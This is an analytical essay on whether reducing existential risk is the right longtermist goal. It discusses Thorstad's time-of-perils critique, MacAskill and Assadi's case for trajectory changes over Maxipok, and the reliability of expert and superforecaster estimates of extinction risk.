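The very high values for a basis point of risk reduction depend on existential risk falling soon and staying low. According to the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that civilisations become able to destroy themselves before they are wise enough to avoid doing so.

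The length of the dangerous period matters a great deal. Suppose that the risk is 20% a century while the danger lasts and one in a million a century afterwards. Thorstad's formula for this case gives the following values for removing one basis point of risk from the present century:

| Length of the dangerous period, counting this century | Worth of one basis point, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 100 |
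| 5 centuries | 41 |
| 10 centuries | 13 |
| 20 centuries | 1.4 |
| 50 centuries | 0.002 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and should enjoy the time left. The risk must also end up very low for a reduction now to be worth much. If it drops only to 1% a century, a basis point of risk reduction is worth no more than 0.01 of a century, however soon the drop comes.

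Ord expects the risk to fall mainly because he thinks humanity could grow wiser. He compares humanity to a young person who may yet learn prudence and patience, and he wants it to reach what he calls existential security, in which the risk is low and stays low. In his replies to Thorstad, he mentions one way to reach it, a constitution for humanity that gives each generation a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget. If this century were allowed a risk of 1%, the next 0.5%, the following one 0.25%, and so on, the cumulative risk would never reach 2%.

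Thorstad thinks Ord says too little about why humanity would become so much wiser, or how this would reduce the risk by a factor of many thousands. He considers greater unity as an example. A world government would serve twenty times as many people as the government of a country with 5% of the world's population, so reducing existential risk could be at most twenty times as important to it. Compared with India or China, which each have over 15%, the factor is less than seven. More patient political institutions would help too, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are. Keeping to a risk budget would also require the cooperation of generations who never agreed to it. Thorstad calculates that if one generation runs a risk of one in ten and the target is one in a million, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

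In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, society divides its workers between producing consumer goods and producing safety. Consumption raises existential risk and safety work lowers it. As people become richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so it makes sense to move workers into safety. If safety work is effective enough, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero, and humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

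Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two objections. First, the people who think existential risk is high mostly blame new technology, such as AI and synthetic biology, rather than consumption, and safety research can also produce dangerous technology. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Second, the model describes how a society would act if it used its resources in the best way. In practice, each country would prefer to leave the expense to others, and politicians rarely look beyond the next election.

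Space settlement is a third reason for hope, because a disaster on one planet would spare the others. It would protect well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligent machine or an engineered virus that had killed everyone on Earth. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, since nothing can reach them quickly, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years.

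Many people expect AI to end the time of perils. Bostrom has suggested that it could put civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) criticises only arguments that do not appeal to AI, and he later set the AI argument aside as too complicated for one paper, which leaves a large gap in his case. But the AI argument has its own problems. AI is also one of the main sources of the present danger, and a single power that could suppress every threat might be the permanent dictatorship that Bostrom and Ord want to prevent.

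Thorstad's critics reply that the hypothesis does not have to be probable. In the simple model, suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million after this century, and that otherwise it stays at 20% forever. A basis point of risk reduction is then worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.0005, or about one century, which is 2,000 times its value if the risk were certain to stay high. The low-risk scenario contributes more to this value than the high-risk one unless its probability is below about five in a million. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes this argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity, once saved from one catastrophe, would survive long enough to reach it. Together these make reducing existential risk a hundred times less valuable, which hardly matters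 if the future could contain 10³⁰ people or more.

Thorstad replies that his critics' case survives each concession only when they consider it alone. In an interview quoted in the discussion that Mathers opened, he calls his strategy "shedding zeros". Longtermists' estimates may shrink by several powers of ten because of later risk, by several more because of population, and further because of how they act on very small probabilities. Together, these reductions could eventually eliminate even a lead of ten or fifteen powers of ten.

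The probability of the hypothesis is still largely a matter of judgement. In an online discussion of Thorstad's 2022 essay, one participant argued that humanity's long survival shows that the risk was low in the past. If it is high now, they reasoned, it must either stay high or fall again, and neither possibility deserves a probability below 10% without further evidence. Another participant objected that Thorstad doubts a more specific claim, that a short period of danger will be followed by very low risk. They added that many patterns of change would keep the risk high. The first participant became less confident but still thought that a probability of one in 100,000 or less would need real evidence. This seems right, since Thorstad's objections show only that nobody has established the hypothesis, not that its probability is below five in a million.

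### Postponing a catastrophe

The value of a basis point also depends on whether an organisation prevents a catastrophe permanently or only postpones it. Suppose a laboratory holds a virus that could kill everyone, and there is a one-basis-point chance that it will escape this century. Two projects could each remove that basis point from this century's risk. Better guards might keep the virus in until 2100, after which the danger would return. Destroying the virus, along with the means of making it again, would remove the danger for good.

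If the future is otherwise safe, with a risk of one in a million per century, preventing the escape for good is worth 100 centuries. If the project only delays the escape by a century, humanity gains just that century, and the project is worth 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001 centuries, a million times less.

In the Mathers discussion, Grilo argues that the easiest way to reduce the risk of extinction in 2025 is to postpone extinction until 2026, not until humanity has settled the universe. He knows of no model that shows how lowering near-term risk raises the chance of reaching lasting safety, and he suspects that it barely does.

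Delay can still be valuable. If the time of perils hypothesis is true, holding off a catastrophe for fifty years may give humanity time to develop a vaccine, sign a treaty or become wiser, and the catastrophe may then never happen. Delay achieves little if nobody uses the time, or if the danger grows in the meantime. An organisation that works by delaying a danger therefore needs to explain what will change before the delay ends.

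### The quantity to put in a goal

For a longtermist, cumulative risk over the whole future matters most, but it makes a poor target because it depends mainly on what later generations do. A relative reduction is not much better, since one per cent of the risk from asteroids is a very different amount from one per cent of the risk from AI. Relative figures still help in estimating a project's effect. A biologist may be able to judge that better air filtration would cut the risk from a pandemic by a tenth without knowing how large that risk is. To compare the project with others, though, the organisation has to multiply that tenth by an estimate of the risk.

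An organisation can more reasonably aim for an absolute reduction in total existential risk up to a stated date, compared with what would have happened without its work. It should use total risk because different dangers overlap. If biological risk this century is *b*, the risk from everything else is *n*, and the two are independent, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *n*). Taking one basis point off *b* lowers the total by (1 − *n*) basis points. If *n* is 20%, that is 0.8 of a basis point, because in a fifth of cases something else would have caused a catastrophe anyway. Using the total also ensures that an organisation gets no credit for removing one danger by creating another.

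A goal of this kind lets an organisation rank some projects without deciding whether the time of perils hypothesis is true. Suppose one project would remove two basis points of extinction risk before 2100, another would remove one, and neither would affect the risk after that. The first is twice as good whether surviving the century is worth five further centuries or a million. The organisation must still take a view on the hypothesis when it compares either project with distributing bed nets, or with work that would mainly lower the risk in later centuries.

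A deadline gives an organisation an incentive to postpone dangers until after it, so the goal needs a second condition. An organisation might aim "to reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe before 2100, without making one more likely afterwards". Under that wording, the laboratory's guards would count only to the extent that they made the virus less likely ever to escape.

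## Is lower existential risk the right thing to maximise?

An organisation that aims only to lower existential risk, as Maxipok recommends, gives no weight to how good the future will be if humanity survives. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that this is a mistake even for people who care only about the long-term future.

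### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action with a baseline in which the time or money goes to waste. *P* is the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if it does. They write *Px* and *Kx* for these quantities if someone takes action *x*, and *Pb* and *Kb* for the baseline. If a future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, the action changes expected value by

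(*Px* − *Pb*) × *Kb* + *Px* × (*Kx* − *Kb*)

They call the part before the plus sign the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe. Anyone who follows Maxipok ignores trajectory impact.

In their main example, Strong World Government, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, with a 1% risk of causing extinction this century. The world's governments can reduce this risk to zero by forming a strong world government. This would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and make government more authoritarian, so civilisation would be worth 5% less at every future time. If we ignore all other dangers and set the value of the future without the world government at 1, then *Pb* = 0.99, *Px* = 1, *Kb* = 1 and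 *Kx* = 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. Forming the government therefore makes the future worse by 0.04, but Maxipok implies that governments should form it, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

Other dangers don't change this verdict. If humanity has only an 80% chance of surviving everything else, both parts shrink by a fifth. But the verdict depends on the terrorist threat lasting only one century. If the 1% risk would otherwise return in each of ten centuries, humanity's chance of surviving it would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The world government would then be the better choice, as long as most of the future's value lay after those ten centuries, because 0.95 is more than 0.90. The example therefore shows that lowering existential risk can make the future worse in expectation, though it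 is not an argument against world government in general.

### Trajectory changes

A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe happens. The term comes from *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013), which also uses it for preventing a catastrophe. The writing of the US Constitution is an example of a trajectory change, because a different group of men would have written a different one, and people still find it hard to change. The invention of the light bulb is an example of faster progress. If Thomas Edison had not invented it, somebody else would have done so a little later, and the world today would look much the same. Beckstead accepted Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress, but pointed out that Bostrom had given no argument that it matters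 more than other trajectory changes.

MacAskill and Assadi think the best opportunities for trajectory changes will come at moments of lock-in, when values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. They expect the most important such moment to be the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can. Others might include the founding of a world government, the first laws on the rights of digital minds, and the division of resources in space. An organisation could try to delay these decisions, for instance by campaigning for a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, or by drafting treaties that lapse unless countries renew them. It could also try to improve them, for instance by working to prevent any one country or company from controlling AGI.

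In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century but that, if it survives, it will achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would then add 0.2 × 10% = 2% of that value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Even raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as guaranteeing survival. In this model, there is more to gain from improving the future than from guaranteeing survival whenever the chance of survival is greater than the fraction of the best feasible value that a surviving future would achieve. If that fraction is 10%, as MacAskill supposes, this holds even if catastrophe is 85% likely.

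The 10% figure is a guess, and an organisation cannot infer from the size of a problem how much of it one more grant would solve. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. He expects work on improving the future to stay neglected, since most people badly want to avoid dying in a catastrophe but few worry about subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now. He also notes that work on AI takeover looked hopelessly speculative a decade ago and became practical only after years of research.

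### Are most futures either excellent or worthless?

Bostrom replied to Beckstead, in an email that Beckstead published with his essay, that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall into two groups, very good and very bad. If they vary continuously, we need "a more complicated calculation". MacAskill and Assadi give the name Dichotomy to a more exact version of the two-group picture: the value of the future will almost certainly be close to either zero or some very high level, and nothing we do can produce anything in between. If this is true, *Kx* is always about the same as *Kb*, and trajectory impact is close to zero. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for believing Dichotomy.

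Societies might converge on good values. Bostrom suggested that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". An argument from economics supports him. People usually benefit less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, but the good they can do for others does not diminish in the same way. Suppose somebody gets ln(*x*) units of satisfaction from spending *x* dollars on themselves and 0.001 × *y* units from spending *y* dollars on moral causes. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds about 1/*x* units, which falls below 0.001 after the first thousand dollars, so they will spend everything beyond that on moral causes. With a billion dollars, they would give away 99.9999% of it. If our descendants are immensely rich, even a weak wish to do good could therefore determine how they use nearly all their resources.

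MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires never run out. A person might want to live as long as possible or to collect star systems, and people who each want to be the richest can compete without limit. People who spend their wealth on moral causes may also choose the wrong ones and build "endless temples to their favoured god". An immortal dictator might know what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid arguments that could change their mind. These replies seem to be strong enough reasons not to be confident in convergence, though some convergence remains possible.

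Another defence is that the value of the future may have an upper limit. For example, if a total well-being of *W* has a value of *W*/(*W* + 1), a future with a *W* of 9 has 90% of the greatest possible value, and one with ten times as much well-being has about 99%. Any reasonably good future would then be close to the best in value. Common sense gives this view some support. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion very happy people, with no war and almost no suffering. Hardly anyone would give it up for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good that future was.

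This defence works only if the limit lies within a narrow range. If it is too low, the world is already close to it and there is little to gain from a long future. If it is too high, futures can still differ greatly in value. Such a limit also implies that the value of our actions depends on how well things went in ancient societies or on distant planets. MacAskill and Assadi's most serious objection is that there seems to be no matching limit to how bad things can be. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so bad futures would still vary enormously in value, and making a bad future less bad could be the best thing to do.

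The last defence is that the best way of using resources may be far better than almost any other. If so, a civilisation that doesn't find it, or doesn't care to use it, achieves almost nothing by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there is some evidence pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best experience possible followed by nearly ten years of neutral experience. Many people would choose the ten years, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience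 is a thousand times better, though humans may be unable to imagine it. MacAskill and Assadi don't say whether the best uses of resources are in fact far better than the rest.

They argue that even then, different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. Suppose one group, with 30% of all resources, uses them in the best way and the others produce almost nothing of value. The future then achieves about 30% of the greatest possible value. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival, raising that group's share by one percentage point adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.8% of the greatest possible value. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds only 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3%. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Beyond Maxipok*, expects trade between groups to make such partly good futures less common. If space were divided among thousands of groups instead of a few, their differences would also tend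 to average out, and nobody could change the total by much.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that we should be uncertain about all of this, and that this uncertainty supports their view. In the world government example, suppose the future would be 5% worse with probability *q*, and that otherwise Dichotomy is true and the future would be just as good. The expected trajectory impact is then −0.05 × *q*, which outweighs the gain of 0.01 if *q* is above 20%. So someone who thinks Dichotomy is 75% likely should still reject the world government. A defender could answer that far more is at stake if Dichotomy is true, so we should act as if it were. MacAskill and Assadi object that this reasoning has no natural stopping point, because if we give extra weight to a theory on which the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest, we should give even more to one on which they are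 ten billion times better.

### Do smaller changes last?

Another argument for Maxipok is that extinction is permanent, whereas later events might wipe out the effects of any reform we make now. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), Andreas Mogensen argued that efforts to improve values and institutions are far more likely to lose their effect over time than efforts to prevent extinction, unless some lock-in preserves them. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely than extinction". Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much.

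MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways lock-in could happen. The first is that rulers could give an AGI the task of enforcing a constitution. Unlike human officials, it could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places and check them against the original for any change in its goals. The second is settling space. If distance makes a star system much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims it first could keep it indefinitely. Short-lived events could also lead to lock-in. For example, a dictator who seized power for ten years could use the time to secure another twenty, and might then acquire AGI and stay in power forever.

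Nobody has observed either kind of lock-in, and an AGI that kept learning about the world might reinterpret its original instructions. But MacAskill and Assadi also point out that Maxipok would not follow even if nothing except extinction had a lasting effect. The right aim would then be the survival of some civilisation, human or not. If AI systems killed everyone and built their own civilisation, that aim would still be met. An organisation that adopted it would have no reason to work on keeping AI under human control, which Ord ranks as the highest priority.

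### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom gave another defence in his reply to Beckstead, writing that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, since being locked into a "radically suboptimal state" is one. Someone could accept this without fully believing Dichotomy. Perhaps most of the bad things that could be locked in would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. An organisation that follows Maxipok would then already aim to prevent them, and cases like Strong World Government would be rare exceptions.

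Bostrom also proposed Maxipok only as a rule of thumb. MacAskill and Assadi test a stricter version, which says that in the decisions that matter most to the long-term future, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. A single important exception refutes that claim, but a rule of thumb only has to give better results than the other rules people might realistically follow. MacAskill and Assadi suggest some alternative projects, but they don't show that an organisation looking for good trajectory changes would usually do more good than one trying to prevent catastrophes.

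Maxipok also has practical advantages. Rival governments can more easily agree that they don't want everyone to die than agree on which values should last forever. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, Tyler John, a researcher and adviser to philanthropists, described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with a particular set of values, a view he called cynical and oversimplified. This is a serious objection to giving one group's values a larger share of the future. It is weaker against delaying irreversible decisions or preventing anyone from gaining too much power, because those leave room for people who disagree.

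These replies justify using Maxipok to compare projects that leave the rest of society much as it was, such as two ways of detecting new viruses, but not projects that reduce risk by concentrating power or restricting freedom. An organisation can foresee the possible loss from those projects, so it has no good reason to leave that loss out of the comparison.

### What if the future is bad?

So far we have assumed that the future is worth having. If *Kb* is negative, the first part of MacAskill and Assadi's formula changes sign, and preventing extinction makes things worse. This is a particular problem for anyone who thinks value has an upper limit but no lower one. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If a happy civilisation in one of them is already nearly as good as the best possible future, then filling them all with suffering would be roughly 10²² times as bad as the best future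 is good. Survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of that outcome were more than about one in 10²². MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to doubt the upper limit rather than to want extinction.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) reaches a less extreme conclusion by another route. Forecasts lose most of their accuracy within decades, so we may have no idea whether life will be good or bad in a million years. If every possible utopia has an equally likely dystopia to match it, the expected value of the far future is zero, and preventing extinction is worth only what it does for people now alive. This would cut the life-years at stake in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity estimate from 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹¹, or 50 years for each of eight billion people. Each life-year would then cost 25,000 times as much to save. Even their lowest estimate would rise from 12.5 cents to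 about $3,100 per life-year, compared with $100 for the best global health charities.

According to the same paper, a 50.1% chance that the future is good would be enough to make biosecurity competitive again on most of the estimates. This looks too low. If good and bad futures are equally large, that chance leaves a net benefit of 0.2% of 10¹⁶, or 2 × 10¹³ life-years, which raises the cost per life-year from between $18 and $50 to between $9,000 and $25,000. To bring the $50 estimate below $100, the chance of a good future would have to be above 75%. A slight tilt towards good futures would be enough if the future population were much larger. There is some reason to expect such a tilt, as MacAskill and Assadi think that far more people in the future will try to do good than harm.

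On other views, extinction matters much less, though survival is not bad. Michael St Jules, another participant in Tremlett's debate, thinks that we should help people who will exist but that creating happy people does no good in itself. On his view, extinction harms the billions of people now alive, but we may be able to improve the lives of far more people in the future, so trajectory changes matter more. Mogensen answered with an example in which the numbers show how well off each possible person is and a dash means that the person never exists.

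| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bob | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Cara | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Dev | – | 2 | – | – |

B seems clearly better than A, since it has two happy people in place of a miserable one. B and C are equally good, because they have the same number of people at the same levels. D is at least as good as C, because it has the same people and the same total. Mogensen wrote that D's total is higher, but the argument doesn't require that. So D is better than A. But D only adds one happy person to A, which makes no difference on St Jules's view. St Jules found the example compelling, but took it as possible evidence that no single ranking of outcomes exists.

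An organisation doesn't have to settle these disputes if it works only on dangers that are bad on every view, such as a permanent regime that tortures its subjects. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* (MacAskill, 2025), a commenter, JackM, argued that improving the future is a safer aim than survival, because survival is good only if the future is. Ben West replied that particular ways of improving the future are much less certain to help. For example, giving legal rights to digital minds might protect them from abuse, but those minds could soon outnumber humans and take power from them. MacAskill accepted West's point and added that a world that has just escaped extinction is likely to be dangerous and badly run, so its future may be worse than average.

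### Alternative goals

The closest alternative to lowering existential risk is Ord's existential security, which *What is existential security* defines as a state in which the total risk across all time is low. In the simple model of constant risk, surviving this century is worth about a million centuries if security follows and five if the risk stays at 20% per century. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and a 10% chance of then reaching security, raising the chance of security by one percentage point is worth about eight times as much as lowering this century's risk by one percentage point.

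This goal gives an organisation a reason to build lasting institutions as well as to deal with individual dangers. But it is harder to measure, since a century of low risk would not show that the risk would stay low. It also does not rule out Strong World Government, which might achieve security effectively. Hobson (2023) objects in *Existential security* that researchers in the field have often assumed that security is attainable and good.

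Cotton-Barratt proposes aiming for "good reflective governance" alongside lower existential risk. He thinks humanity would have to make a great many decisions correctly to reach an excellent future, and is very unlikely to do so by luck. Almost all excellent futures would therefore come from some process that reliably makes good decisions and corrects its mistakes. Like extinction, such a process would tend to last, because good decision-makers would take care to hand over to successors at least as good. That persistence lets us say something about the distant future, even though he thinks we can rarely plan in detail for more than about twenty years or foresee much beyond a thousand.

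He advises against trying to set up the process within those twenty years, because nobody yet knows what it needs, and a thoughtful dictatorship that lacks some crucial value might last just as long. For now, he would promote truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, and study what good governance of this kind would involve. An organisation can act on these, but they would also suit almost any other goal, and there is no agreed way to tell how much closer they have brought us to such a process.

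MacAskill's version of this idea is viatopia, a society that is on course for a near-best future even if it doesn't yet know what that would look like. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, he suggests that it would have material abundance, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war, and would keep many possible futures open. Some of these are easier to observe than the quality of a society's reflection. But MacAskill calls the list provisional and gives no weights, so an organisation can't use it to decide how much openness to trade for a given amount of safety. One reader asked when aiming for viatopia would lead to different choices from solving the most urgent problems one at a time.

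The most general alternative is to maximise the expected value of the long-term future. Bostrom warned Beckstead that weakening a principle to make it more likely to be true eventually leads to "do what is best", which is of no practical use. MacAskill and Assadi try to avoid this by focusing on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, a 0.1% change is equivalent to eight basis points of existential risk. Estimating such a change is harder than estimating a change in risk, because *K* has no agreed unit and people with different values will put different numbers on it.

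An organisation can use this goal to check its projects without knowing *K* itself. A project is better than the baseline if *Px* × *Kx* is greater than *Pb* × *Kb*, so all it needs to know about *K* is the ratio of *Kx* to *Kb*, or how much better or worse the project would make a surviving future. For a new vaccine, it can usually assume the ratio is one and look only at the risk. For a worldwide surveillance system that raised the chance of survival from 90% to 92%, it would have to be confident that the system would make a surviving future no more than about 2% worse.

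## Can forecasts show whether existential risk has fallen?

An organisation that aims to lower existential risk needs a way to tell whether the risk has fallen. The obvious method is to ask people who study the dangers how likely a catastrophe is, ask them again a few years later, and compare the answers. This is useful only if their estimates closely track the real risk, and there is very little evidence to check them against.

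### Why nobody can count the risk

An insurer can measure the risk of house fires by dividing the number of fires by the number of houses. This kind of probability is a frequency, and measuring it takes many similar cases. There is only one humanity, and it has never died out. Most estimates of existential risk are therefore Bayesian probabilities, which are degrees of belief that people revise as they learn more.

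Our survival so far is weaker evidence of low existential risk than it seems. Suppose a thousand planets like Earth each faced a 50% risk of extinction over the last century, and another thousand each faced a 0.1% risk. About 500 planets in the first group and 999 in the second would still have people on them. Someone who did not know which group they lived in could lean towards the safer one, because about twice as many of its planets survived. Their planet's history would not help them decide, because no surviving planet has a record of its own people dying out. Researchers call this gap in the record an anthropic shadow.

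Waiting to see which forecast is right would not help much either. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, another puts it at 6%, and we think they are equally likely to be right. If humanity is still here in 2101, the probability that the first forecaster was right rises only from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.94), or 51.3%.

### How researchers estimate it

In a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox review the methods behind 67 published claims about the likelihood of extinction, the collapse of civilisation and similar disasters. They rate each method for its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful the results are to policymakers. The main methods are these:

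| Method | Where the probability comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | General facts, such as our place in the sequence of all humans who will ever live | The answer depends on assumptions that no evidence settles |
| Extrapolation and simple models | The record of smaller disasters, or the chance of each step towards a large one | Different readings of the same data give very different answers |
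| Fault trees and Bayesian networks | A map of the failures that could combine, with a probability for each | The analyst must know the system in detail |
| Adapted scientific models | Climate, epidemic or asteroid models, applied to extreme cases | Few people have the skill, and most models were not built for extremes |
| One expert's judgement | Personal opinion | Experts are often overconfident and seldom show their reasoning |
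| Surveys | The average or median of many opinions | Experts may share the same biases |
| Structured group judgement | Experts who compare reasons and then revise their answers | It is slow, and groups can agree for social reasons |
| Prediction markets | The prices at which people trade bets | Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity dies out |

The results of the simple models depend heavily on the analyst. Two analyses of influenza research multiplied the same two probabilities: that a laboratory worker becomes infected, and that safety measures then fail to contain the infection. Their estimates of the risk of a pandemic differed by a factor of more than ten million. Data on near misses can improve such estimates. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that none will hit in a given century. If none do, that century's record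 of impacts will suggest too low a risk, and counting the asteroids that passed close by will give a better estimate.

Prediction markets give traders little incentive to price extinction risk accurately. Suppose a contract pays $100 in 2101 if humanity survives. A trader who thinks extinction is 6% likely can pay as much for the contract as one who thinks it is 1% likely, because money will be of no use to either of them if humanity goes extinct. The forecasting website Metaculus awards points instead of money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that Metaculus users' average estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 9% in February 2025. The paper repeats a warning that this estimate is probably too low, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival won't be alive to care about losing points.

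Beard, Rowe and Fox find that about 45% of the sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion with no specific model or data behind it. They find no single best method. Bayesian networks, adapted scientific models and structured group judgement do best overall, but they are also among the hardest for a small team to use. The reviewers would like to see more structured group judgement, and the largest attempt at it so far took place in 2022.

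### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views of existential risk could persuade each other. According to Bridget Williams, who helped to write up the results on biological risk, 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people who have predicted world events unusually well, mostly over periods of up to two years. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Over four stages, all the participants made their own forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

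The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 9% and 20%. In the tournament, extinction included a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Its questions left out permanent dictatorship and stagnation, so the figures cover only part of existential risk as Bostrom and Ord define it.

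The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the median risk of extinction was 0.38% among superforecasters and about 3% among AI experts. Months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the organisers' paper, calls this the "most puzzling scientific question" from the tournament, since participants had exchanged millions of words and had money to gain by persuading each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

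Some participants had simpler explanations. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and forgetting the details by the time comments arrived, usually more than a week later. Another doubted that written comments were a good way to discuss such complicated questions.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common. Just over half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. People who don't take existential risk seriously are unlikely to spend four months discussing it, so the experts who stayed may have been more worried than their colleagues.

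The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the choice of people. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the public, and the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the question asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", and gave different examples. Commenters on the institute's announcement asked whether the experts' figures were also partly a result of asking for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for people who had already considered the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on the participants.

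### Did the best forecasters see more or less risk?

If the people who predicted the next few years well had also agreed about extinction, there would be some reason to trust them on extinction. By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

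Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which is when it happened. They overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

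The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about extinction. The difference in worry between the most accurate quarter of participants and the rest was not statistically significant. This finding does not narrow the gap between 1% and 6%, and it weakens the common argument that the superforecasters' figure is preferable because they are better at forecasting. Beard, Rowe and Fox report that superforecasters' advantage in an earlier project shrank when they had to predict more than a year ahead. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

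### Newer panels and surveys

Surveys since the tournament have concentrated on AI. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The wording made as much difference as the disagreement between the tournament's two groups. Individual estimates vary far more. Growiec and Prettner list figures from 0%, given by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, given by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy.

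Another group of researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes three rounds held in late 2025. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, but the ratings can still draw only on evidence that at least one of the experts has.

The most useful project for tracking risk over time is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 LEAP for the first time repeated a question from its opening survey, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question to the same panel is much better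 than comparing unrelated surveys.

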